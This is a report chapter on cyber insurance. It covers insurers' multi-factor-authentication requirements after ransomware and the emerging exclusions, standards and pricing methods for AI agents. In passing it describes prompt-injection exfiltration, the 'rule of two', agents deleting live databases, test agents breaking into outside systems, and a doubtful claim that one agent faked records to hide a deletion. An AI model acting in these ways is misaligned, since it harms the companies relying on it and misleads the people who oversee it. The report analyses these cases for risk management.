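In 2001, the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that every company would buy network security insurance and that insurers would give discounts for safer systems. Nearly twenty years later, Woods and Moore found little sign of this in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* They interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and reviewed earlier research, including a study of 44 application forms that collected only "very rudimentary information" about applicants' technology. Insurers took no account of information security in 45% of the pricing formulas they had filed with American regulators. Large clients often skipped the form and answered questions by phone, and some questions went unanswered.

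Discounts were too small to matter much. One underwriter said "it is not like a 10% discount if you take good logs", and Woods and Moore concluded that most controls cost far more than they saved in premiums. If a company paid a premium of 50,000 and could introduce multi-factor authentication for 30,000, a 5% discount would save it 2,500 a year. That would persuade only a company that was already close to introducing it.

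Policies also contained few security duties, partly because of how insurers sell them. Many companies buy cover through a broker, who typically earns a percentage of the premium and so has little reason to negotiate a lower price in return for stricter duties. Brokers also tended to steer applicants towards the insurers with the easiest application process, so insurers that asked harder questions lost business. In *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, a report for the British think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) concluded that most of the market had not used financial incentives or security obligations to improve customers' security.

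### Ransomware makes insurers stricter

Criminals use ransomware to lock a victim's files and demand payment for unlocking them. MacColl and colleagues cite an estimate that the average payment rose from $84,116 in late 2019 to $220,298 in early 2021. Many cyber policies covered ransoms, so insurers' losses grew too. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that buyers sought out the insurers with the lowest standards and prices until ransomware "shattered this equilibrium".

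Cyber insurance prices rose steeply. The table shows the increases recorded by Marsh, a large insurance broker, and draws on its *Global commercial insurance rates continue to moderate* (2022) and Insurance Journal's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Keep Moderating, With Exception of Cyber* (2022).

| Quarter | Price increase, United States | Price increase, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2021 | 96% | 73% |
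| October to December 2021 | 130% | 92% |
| January to March 2022 | 110% | 102% |

A 130% increase would raise a premium from 50,000 to 115,000. Some companies could hardly get cover at any price, according to *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by Marsh's parent company, Marsh McLennan. Marsh's specialists listed 12 security controls and found that a company lacking any of them was more likely to be refused cover. Insurers most often brought up three: multi-factor authentication, software that detects attacks on individual computers, and close management of powerful accounts.

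According to JD Supra (2022), more insurers began to require multi-factor authentication after the Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021, which shut the largest oil pipeline in the United States for several days. By August 2022, most insurers required multi-factor authentication, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

Insurers are much more persuasive when they refuse cover than when they offer a discount. The company that would not spend 30,000 to save 2,500 might well spend it to keep a policy that covers a loss of 1 million, especially if an important customer requires its suppliers to be insured.

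### How many companies adopted it

*Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (Risk & Insurance, 2025) reports that between 90% and 100% of the companies in Marsh's data now use multi-factor authentication. Marsh's published results don't include a comparable figure from before 2020, so the size of the increase is unknown. The data is also self-reported, and a company that wants insurance has a good reason to say it uses it.

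A company can also truthfully answer yes when it uses multi-factor authentication on only some of its systems. Scott Stransky, who led Marsh McLennan's research, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies do this "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA". These companies meet the insurer's condition with as little effort as possible, much like the company in the four-week example that chose the checklist over the review.

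### Did companies with the control make fewer claims?

Marsh McLennan's 2023 study is the best evidence on this question. The researchers matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with American insurance claims from November 2020 to November 2021. They also counted incidents that companies reported to their insurers but that caused no insured loss. For each control, they divided the chance of an incident among companies without it by the chance among companies with it, so a ratio of 2 would mean that companies without the control were twice as likely to have an incident.

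| Control | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication for all remote logins | 1.25 |
| Multi-factor authentication for all administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| Multi-factor authentication for the most sensitive data and systems | 0.84 |
| All three of these uses | 1.44 |
| Advanced software for detecting attacks on individual computers | 2.23 |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
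| Tools that automatically enforce secure settings | 5.58 |

A ratio of 1.44 means that if 13% of companies without full multi-factor authentication had an incident, about 9% of those with it did. The difference is worthwhile but much smaller than for several other controls. Multi-factor authentication on its own did not make Marsh McLennan's list of the ten most useful measures, even though insurers had put it at the top of theirs.

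The two ratios below 1 are odd because they mean that companies protecting their administrator accounts, or their most sensitive data, had incidents more often. The extra login step is very unlikely to have caused attacks. Companies with more valuable data may both protect it better and attract more criminals, or the difference may be chance. Marsh McLennan did not publish the number of companies or any margins of error, so readers can't tell which.

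The ratio of 5.58 for secure settings has the same problems. Only 4% of companies lacked those tools, so the ratio depends on a small group, which probably had other weaknesses too. The researchers looked at each control separately and did not adjust for the others. Their results are good evidence that better-protected companies made fewer claims, but poor evidence of how much any one control helped.

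Marsh's follow-up study in 2025 covered thousands of organisations and compared forms of multi-factor authentication. Some forms resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away login details. Companies using these forms were 9% less likely to suffer a breach than companies using other forms, according to Reinsurance News. NetDiligence's *Ransomware Advisory Board* (2026) warns that attackers routinely get around weak forms, such as codes sent by text message. An insurer that still asks only whether a company has multi-factor authentication therefore learns less from the answer than it did in 2021.

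### The insurers' effect and the criminals'

Companies had other reasons to improve their logins in 2021. Ransomware was in the news, and losing its systems for a month could put a company out of business even if it was insured. SecurityWeek makes this objection to the later RUSI report, pointing out that the need to survive, make a profit and satisfy shareholders also encourages good security.

A good test would compare similar companies with and without insurance, or applicants just before and after an insurer introduced the requirement, but Marsh McLennan made neither comparison. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023) relied on expert interviews and workshops. It concluded that losses had led to stricter requirements, but that the overall effect on the number and severity of ransomware attacks "remains to be seen".

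Fewer claims would not prove that companies had become safer either, because an insurer can lower its claim rate by turning away riskier applicants. Suppose 80 of an insurer's 100 applicants use multi-factor authentication and each have a 10% chance of a claim, while the other 20 don't use it and each have a 20% chance. If the insurer covers everyone, it can expect 12 claims, a rate of 12%. If it turns away the 20 and they change nothing, its rate falls to 10%, although no company is safer. Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023) similarly conclude in *Between a Rock and a Hard(ening) Place* that insurance can at best reduce the ransomware threat for those who can get it.

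Even so, insurers probably did speed up adoption. Experts had recommended these controls for years, but many companies had been slow to introduce them. Ransomware gave everyone a general reason to worry about security, while insurers named a specific measure and set a deadline, the renewal date. They also made the consequences of inaction certain, whereas an attack might never come. But insurers became stricter in response to the same attacks that frightened their customers, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the change.

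### A false answer voids a policy

Travelers, an American insurer, issued a cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer, effective 4 April 2022. The chief executive of ICS had signed the application and a separate form about multi-factor authentication. According to H-ISAC's *Hacking Health Care* (2022), these documents stated that ICS used multi-factor authentication for remote access, among other things. Ransomware hit ICS in May.

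According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers alleged that its investigators then found ICS was using multi-factor authentication only to protect its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet, and not for the server or anything else. Travelers sued in July, arguing that it would not have issued the policy if it had known.

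In August, the two companies jointly asked the court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. ICS lost cover for the May attack and every other claim. Because ICS agreed, no judge had to decide whether its answers were false or mattered.

ICS had also suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020, when attackers got in with an administrator's username and password. It told Travelers it had since improved its security. If Travelers was right about the firewall, neither a real attack nor an insurer's question had led ICS to protect its server with a second login step. ICS is only one company, but its case is a reason not to assume that either pressure is enough by itself.

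Under American law, an applicant can lose its cover because of an unintentional false answer, according to *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully*, a note by the insurance broker Lockton. The answer has to matter to the insurer's decision to offer cover, but it need not relate to the claim.

Travelers relied on a signature, as the US government did under its attestation rule. But an insurer has a strong reason to investigate when a customer makes a claim, and investigating only those customers is much cheaper than inspecting every applicant. Because this check comes after the attack, it can save the insurer money but can't protect the customer.

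The threat of losing cover may also become less effective if insurers use it too often. Woods and Moore describe how investigators of large payment card data thefts nearly always found that the victim had broken the card industry's security rules. Companies concluded that they would be penalised whatever they did, and had less reason to spend money on complying. Lockton reports that cyber applications have become longer and more complex, which gives insurers more answers to dispute. *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations* (Lawton, 2022) suggests that the ICS case could instead change how underwriters assess such answers when companies apply, which would be fairer and more useful to honest applicants.

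### Competition returns

Insurers call a market "hard" when cover is scarce and expensive, and "soft" when cover is plentiful and cheap. In a soft market, an insurer that requires an unpopular control may lose the customer to a rival that doesn't. Insurers might all be better off if they agreed to require the control, as the card companies did with their joint standard, but Woods and Moore think such an agreement would probably break competition law. The 2021 RUSI report nevertheless recommended that British insurers agree on minimum security requirements for small and medium-sized companies.

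Global cyber insurance prices started falling in the third quarter of 2023. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that they fell another 4% in the third quarter of 2026, the thirteenth quarterly fall in a row, although American prices were flat. British companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion were paying 19% less, according to Dyson (2026) for S&P Global, and a Marsh broker called the British market "a bit of a bloodbath". Insurers were also broadening their cover and competing hardest for first-time buyers, whose security they know least about.

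Insurers told Dyson they were still choosy, but one gave the example of declining a risk when the price was too low, which is different from declining a customer because its security is inadequate. Hemenway does report closer scrutiny of some risks, including those linked to AI and ransomware.

There is no sign that insurers have stopped requiring multi-factor authentication, and they have little reason to. When nearly every applicant already has it, an insurer loses almost no business by requiring it. Competition is more likely to affect how closely insurers check applicants' answers and whether they add new requirements. A requirement that few companies meet today, such as a threat model for every AI agent, would drive away far more customers.

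Other controls have also spread. Among the companies in Marsh's data, use of software that detects attacks on individual computers rose from 82% in the 2023 report to 91% in the 2025 report. Much of this increase may have come while prices were still rising, because the researchers had matched the earlier answers to claims from 2020 and 2021. The figures therefore don't establish that security kept improving as prices fell.

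### Why a threat model is harder to require

Multi-factor authentication suited insurers unusually well. Ransomware produced large claims that insurers could count, and stolen passwords were a known way for attackers to get in. The remedy was already on sale and was much the same for a factory as for a law firm. An underwriter with little technical knowledge could ask about it in one question, and an investigator could later check whether a particular server had it.

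Agents have not yet produced losses of that kind for insurers. Dyson reports that AI has so far affected cyber claims mostly through more convincing scam emails and deepfakes. An insurer that has paid few claims for agents' mistakes has no obvious loss to prevent and little evidence about which controls would work.

A threat model is also different for every system. An underwriter can easily ask whether one exists, but judging whether it missed an important threat takes expertise and some knowledge of the agent. Some insurers check applicants by scanning their systems from the internet, but a scan won't show which tools and credentials an agent has inside the company. A threat model can also be out of date within a week if someone adds a tool.

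An insurer would also find it difficult to prove that an answer about threat modelling was false. Travelers could point to a server without multi-factor authentication, but a missed threat would be much weaker evidence that a company had not properly considered what could go wrong, because even a good team misses some.

Insurers' statistics are also biased towards simple questions. Marsh McLennan converted every answer to yes or no and left out questions with free-text answers. A threat model is mostly text, so a study like this could record whether a company had one but not whether it was any good. Without evidence of quality, an underwriter will find it hard to justify a requirement that competitors don't impose.

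The closest thing to threat modelling in Marsh's data is the tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined attack and decide how they would respond. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that this kind of planning was associated with fewer breach claims, even though its purpose is to deal with breaches that have already happened. The exercises may reveal weaknesses that staff then fix, or careful companies may hold more exercises and also protect themselves better in other ways. Either way, if an insurer asks only whether a company holds exercises, some companies will soon hold very short ones just to be able to say yes.

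An insurer could get some of the benefit of a threat model by asking about the controls that a threat model would probably recommend. It could ask whether an agent can delete live data, whether it can reach the backups, and whether it can send money without a person's approval. An investigator could check these answers after an accident. The first question would have exposed the danger to Lemkin's database at Replit, if someone had looked up the answer instead of guessing. But a standard list can only include threats the insurer already knows about, and it would easily miss a danger that comes from one company's particular combination of tools.

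## Insurers decide how to cover AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Insurers were covering AI agents' mistakes before most had decided to. A policy written for hacked servers or bad professional advice often doesn't mention AI, so the insurer may have to pay when an agent causes the loss. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds this silent coverage in professional indemnity, public liability, cyber and directors' liability policies. The law firm Fenwick gives the example of a cyber policy that pays for a data breach involving an AI system.

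Silent coverage gives insurers no influence over how companies deploy agents, because an underwriter who never asks about agents can't charge more for a risky one or insist on a safer design. Since 2025, insurers have started adding exclusions to existing policies and selling affirmative coverage, which names the risk and sets terms for it.

### How much of the cover is silent

Trout and colleagues write that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was silent and unpriced as of March 2026. Their source is a fact sheet from Aon, an insurance broker that employs three of the paper's co-authors, and they don't explain how Aon reached the figure. They also cite a trade article for the claim that many insurers don't know how exposed they are because "they have no data". If that is right, the 90% figure can only be an informed guess. It is still plausible, because policies that name AI are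 new and scarce.

They also see a warning sign in two other figures. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, think their customers manage AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses report mature governance of autonomous agents.

*LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*, published in January 2026 by the market's trade body, the Lloyd's Market Association, reports a survey from mid-2025. In 45% of answers, underwriters called customers' risk management adequate "in most cases". In 37% they called it adequate to prevent a severe loss, and in 18% they called it inadequate. The share calling it adequate is 45% or 82%, depending on whether the 37% are included.

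The Lloyd's Market Association received only 144 responses, and they concerned AI in general, including self-driving cars and contaminated food. The scenario closest to one involving an agent was an AI malfunction that takes a company's systems offline. The percentages for that scenario are consistent with a group of eight respondents.

The second figure is from a Deloitte survey, which found that 21% of companies had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. But 74% planned to deploy agentic AI within two years, so many may have had few agents to govern, and "mature" is a higher standard than "adequate". The two surveys therefore don't show that underwriters are wrong about their customers. Respondents' difficulty answering the Lloyd's survey is more telling. It arose partly because insurers collect little data on customers' use of AI, so underwriters had no good way to know whether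 their confidence was justified.

### What the exclusions remove

Lawsuits gave insurers a reason to act before they had better data. Trout and colleagues report that American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from 2024. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, responded with three optional exclusions for general liability policies, which have been available since January 2026.

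General liability insurance covers other people's claims against a company for bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The table follows the descriptions that Verisk, ISO's parent company, gave to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, but its examples are invented.

| Exclusion | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI | Example of a claim that loses cover |
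|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | An agent's wrong instructions cause a fire at a customer's building |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | A company's chatbot falsely accuses a rival of fraud |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work | A heater with AI-written control software burns its buyer |

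ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues call this definition workable for an exclusion, but point out that it treats a program that only returns text the same as an agent that takes actions. A company with a harmless document summariser would lose the same cover as one with an unsupervised purchasing agent, so the exclusion gives neither a reason to choose the safer system.

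Nobody seems to have published a count of the insurers that use these exclusions. In April 2026, John Farley of the broker Gallagher said "a few carriers" were starting to adopt them, according to Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (2026). By August, the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin was seeing more insurers apply to state regulators for permission to use them, and told Jergler that adoption would probably follow soon. Other insurers, including WR Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, have filed their own forms. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved more than 80% of AI exclusion forms. Approval only allows an insurer to use a form, so it doesn't show how many customers have lost cover.

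All three ISO exclusions depend on the phrase "arising out of", which an insurer and its customer can read differently. Suppose an agent drafts a maintenance schedule, an engineer approves it without checking, and a neglected machine injures a visitor. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI because the agent wrote the schedule. The customer could reply that it arose out of the engineer's carelessness. American courts have often required only a loose causal link for this phrase, but they also tend to interpret exclusions narrowly, so the result may vary from state to state. If courts read the phrase broadly, the exclusions would remove more cover every year as employees use AI for more routine work.

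But these exclusions have little to do with the typical agent accident. If an agent deletes its company's database or pays a thief, the company has no one to compensate for injury or defamation, so it would claim on its cyber or crime policy.

### Losses without an attacker

Cyber insurers have not settled on an approach. In August 2026, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the language (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). One open question is whether an autonomous AI system fits a policy's definition of a cyber attacker. This became a practical matter that summer, when AI companies' test agents broke into outside systems.

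Much cyber cover assumes that somebody broke in. Agents can cause the same damage in ways that fit this assumption badly:

- If a company's own agent deletes live data with credentials the company gave it, there is no intruder. Cover for unauthorised access may not apply, though cover for system failures might.
- In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants the instruction but the agent sends the data out using its own valid access. The insurer and the customer could disagree about whether anyone gained access without permission.
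- If another company's agent breaks in, the access is clearly unauthorised, but perhaps no person intended it. A policy that requires a malicious act may not pay.

The Lloyd's Market Association treats AI as a type of software, so an agent falls within the definition of "Computer System" in the association's model cyber clauses. An insurer using those clauses can't easily argue that an agent is outside the policy altogether. But meeting the definition doesn't by itself make an agent's mistake an event the policy covers.

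Until insurers agree on wording, a company may learn whether it is covered only when it makes a claim. This weakens any effect insurance has on deployment, because a manager who doesn't know who would pay for a loss can't properly weigh that loss against the cost of a review.

### Policies that name AI

Some insurers now sell affirmative coverage, and Trout and colleagues describe two forms of it. AXA XL adds terms for generative AI to its cyber insurance, while Munich Re, Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offer standalone products. According to Rooprai and Saini, Munich Re, Armilla and AXA XL cover risks such as models that perform worse than expected, false outputs and intellectual property infringement.

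Most of those risks concern a model's output, but the accidents at Replit and at Railway's customer resulted from what an agent was able to do. A buyer should therefore check whether "underperformance" includes an agent that performs well but acts on the wrong database.

The standalone policies pay up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times that much, and describe the policies as expensive, in short supply and often narrow in what they cover. TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* reports that Aon expects companies to adopt this insurance more slowly than they adopted cover for earlier digital risks.

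The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry body, surveyed 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions in six countries. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and Trout and colleagues report that over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But an extra 10% on a premium of 50,000 is only 5,000, which would pay for very little expert examination of an agent. Insurers selling at that price would have to rely on short questionnaires or tests others have already run.

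### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC offers a certificate based on AIUC-1, a standard it published in 2025 for companies that build or deploy agents. The standard covers security, safety and reliability. To limit false outputs, for example, it calls for filters that check answers against their sources and for citations that users can see. Outside evaluators then test the agent, which has to reach set scores in standard tests that are repeated every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard each quarter, and its second update of 2026 dealt with agents' permissions and their connections to tools.

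Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (a different ISO), sets out general management practices. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI focuses on cybersecurity. In their comparison, only AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach a particular score. This precision makes AIUC-1 more rigid and burdensome, and means companies have to keep up with changing requirements.

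Trout and three other listed authors have a conflict of interest in making this comparison, because they work for AIUC, which both maintains the standard and sells insurance. The paper discloses the conflict, and the remaining authors take no position on whether AIUC-1 is better than its rivals. AIUC benefits if insurers start to require its certificate for cover, so claims data showing that certified agents cause fewer losses would be more convincing than this comparison.

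Quarterly testing improves on the American attestation form and suits systems that change often. But standard tests can't detect a danger specific to one company's systems. Lemkin's agent could have passed a test of obedience and accuracy even though its preview and live apps shared a database.

### Does any insurer ask for a threat model?

None of these accounts of the market mentions an insurer that requires a threat model before an agent goes live. This is only weak evidence that no insurer does, because insurers rarely publish their negotiations with large customers. Aon comes closest, reporting that underwriters of directors' liability look at risk registers, model testing and controls on outside suppliers, but a risk register could contain a full threat model or just a one-line rating of AI risk.

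Trout and colleagues propose a long list of questions for underwriters to ask. The questions cover whether the agent recommends actions or carries them out, how open-ended its job is, what access it has, and whether the company can reverse a bad change. Underwriters would also request pre-deployment test logs and an incident response plan. The list does not include a threat model, although a team would need to have done much of the same thinking to answer well.

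It would be especially useful to ask, as Trout and colleagues suggest, whether the person responsible for AI risk can explain the "rule of two". The rule allows an agent at most two of the three abilities that EchoLeak exploited in Microsoft's Copilot: reading untrusted text, reaching private data and sending data out. It counts making important internal changes as the same ability as sending data out. The five-tool agent that Leath and Huang scanned has all three abilities. The rule is nearly as easy to check as multi-factor authentication, but it addresses only attacks that start with planted text, so an agent that never reads anything from outsiders can satisfy it and still delete the customer list by mistake.

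Underwriters also need accurate accounts of past accidents to know what to ask. Trout and colleagues classify the Replit deletion as an "alignment failure", in which the agent pursued the wrong objective, and repeat the doubtful claim that it faked records as a cover-up. An insurer that accepted this account would focus on the model's honesty, but asking where the live data was stored would have done more to prevent the loss.

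### Pricing an agent with no loss history

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there are few claims involving agents, and old ones soon stop being a guide to new systems. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months, which is about an eightfold increase over a one-year policy.

Their alternative is to estimate the loss from tests of the agent itself:

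Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared risk) / (1 − profit margin)

*Severity* is the cost of an incident, which an insurer can estimate from similar human mistakes and from testers' attempts to make the agent do as much damage as possible. The insurer estimates *probability* from trials of the agent on realistic work. *Exposure* is how much the customer uses the agent. The next three terms adjust the price for the agent's design, the customer's industry and the chance that many customers have losses at once.

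In this invented example, an agent at a financial company performs 200,000 tasks a year. One task in 100,000 causes a covered loss, which costs 15,000 on average. The company can either let the agent change live data freely or require a person's approval.

| Step | Changes live data freely | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (2 incidents × 15,000) | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| System factor (1.5 or 1.0) | 45,000 | 30,000 |
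| Sector factor (1.2) | 54,000 | 36,000 |
| Shared-risk factor (1.25) | 67,500 | 45,000 |
| Premium with a 10% profit margin | 75,000 | 50,000 |

Requiring approval saves the company 25,000 a year, the same discount that made the review worthwhile in the four-week example. A discount like this could change a decision, provided the insurer quotes both figures before the company designs the agent.

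The probability is the weak point. If testers run 10,000 tasks and see no failures, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the rate in the example. At that rate, the first premium would be 2.25 million. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks without a failure. An insurer could also count the same control twice, because an agent that needs approval should fail less often in the trials and also gets the lower system factor.

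*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed method, which prices each task from the agent's log. A program sorts the logged actions into types such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money, then scores each action on five features, including how far the damage could spread and whether anyone could undo it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data adds nothing to the expected claim.

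The program combines the scores with information about the customer to estimate the insurer's loss on the task, L. The premium is:

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

E[L] is the average loss, and CVaR₉₅ is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. The insurer chooses θ, which sets how much it charges on top of the average loss, and λ, which sets how much it charges for the risk of a very bad outcome. In another invented example, a task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a claim that would cost the insurer 36,000, so the average loss is 36. All the claims fall in the worst 5% of cases, where the average loss is 720. If θ is 20% and λ is 5%, the premium is about 79, made up of 43.20 based on the average loss and 36, nearly half the total, for the risk of a very bad outcome.

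Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. A single price for every customer of a product was off by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for their method. The comparison favours the method because the researchers' own rules also produced the "true" losses. Experts reviewed 300 of those loss estimates and accepted 295 unchanged, which suggests the rules are reasonable, but real claims would be a stronger test.

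The risk score did less well on real logs. Across 5,000 logs of coding agents, it reached 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A more complex model trained on the raw logs reached only 0.676. Either would help an insurer sort agents into broad groups but would be an unreliable basis for an exact price.

Their most useful conclusion is that insurers can use the method to price an agent only if it has a defined role, meaning one type of task with limited permissions, so that past runs resemble future ones. They write that general-purpose agents "are not insurable objects by themselves". If insurers agree, a company that wants cover will have to decide what its agent is for and restrict its access to match, which is much of what a threat model is supposed to achieve.

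However, a log exists only after an agent has run. If insurers price from logs and don't say where the runs should take place, they could encourage companies to launch first and seek cover later. Insurers could avoid this by requiring the first logs to come from a copy of the system with made-up data.

### When many agents fail together

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, so that premiums from the many customers without a loss cover the claims of the few who have one. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. A flaw in one widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers in the same week. A court ruling that makes companies liable for their agents' promises could do the same without any technical fault.

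Xu and colleagues show why selling more policies doesn't solve this. In their model, a shared failure happens with probability q. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim falls towards a fixed amount instead of towards zero:

q(1 − q) × (average claim in a shared failure − average claim otherwise)²

Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance of a shared failure each year, and that the average claim per policy is 50,000 in a year with a shared failure and 1,000 in any other year. The long-run average is 1,980 per policy. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year is from that average, never falls below 6,860, however many policies the insurer sells. An insurer that sold 10,000 policies at 3,000 each would collect 30 million and owe 500 million in a year with a shared failure.

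Insurers currently protect themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures that start with the model's supplier. Trout and colleagues think this is reasonable for a new market but admit that the exclusion is hard to apply. If an agent sends a customer false information, the cause could be the model, the company's instructions or an outdated document the agent consulted, and nobody can tell which without detailed logs. This gives insurers a reason to require logging, which would also help companies notice failures sooner.

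Nothing on this scale has happened so far. Many developers keep a second supplier's model ready in case the first fails, and suppliers offer several models with different weaknesses. A company can also reduce its share of a common loss by limiting what its agent can do, since a faulty model does less harm when it can't move money. An insurer that charges every customer the same amount for shared risk misses a chance to reward companies that set such limits.

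### Do the terms change what companies deploy?

An exclusion can make a review worthwhile because the company then bears a loss it could have prevented. In the four-week example, suppose the company's existing policy covers half the loss without mentioning agents. The review saves the company 60,000 but costs 80,000, so the company ships the agent without one. If the insurer excludes agents at the next renewal, the review saves the company 120,000 and is worth doing.

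An exclusion prompts a review only if the company knows about it. If nobody reads the new wording, the company skips the review as before and also carries an uninsured risk. Even if the finance department notices, the product team that sets the launch date may not hear of it. An insurer or broker could ask the customer to list its agents at renewal, and then state in writing which ones are not covered.

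Trout and colleagues base their optimism largely on other industries. Their best precedent is anaesthesia in the United States, where insurers and doctors pooled data on malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted the practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance, and deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other improvements in medicine probably contributed to the fall. That work also depended on having many similar claims to study, which insurers don't yet have for agents.

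There is much less evidence about AI agents themselves. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which some 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI projects over concerns about errors and malfunctions, but this reflects worry about the technology rather than a response to an insurance policy. Jergler describes filings, and Rooprai and Saini describe policy reviews, but neither article gives a case of a company delaying or redesigning an agent because of its insurer. Such cases may exist but go unreported, since a company has little reason to announce that an underwriter found its agent unsafe.

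Competition is likely to limit what any single insurer can demand, as it did in cyber insurance before ransomware. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, which insure the insurers, to press for minimum standards across the market, including least privilege, which limits an agent to the tools and data it needs. Reinsurers are well placed to do this because they would bear much of the cost of a failure that hit many companies at once. They could start with one or two requirements that most companies can already meet.

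Insurers usually question companies once a year, at renewal, but a company can launch an agent on any day. An agent that goes live a month after renewal could run for eleven months before an underwriter hears of it. Insurers could close that gap by covering a new agent only if the company reports it and answers questions about its access before giving it live credentials.
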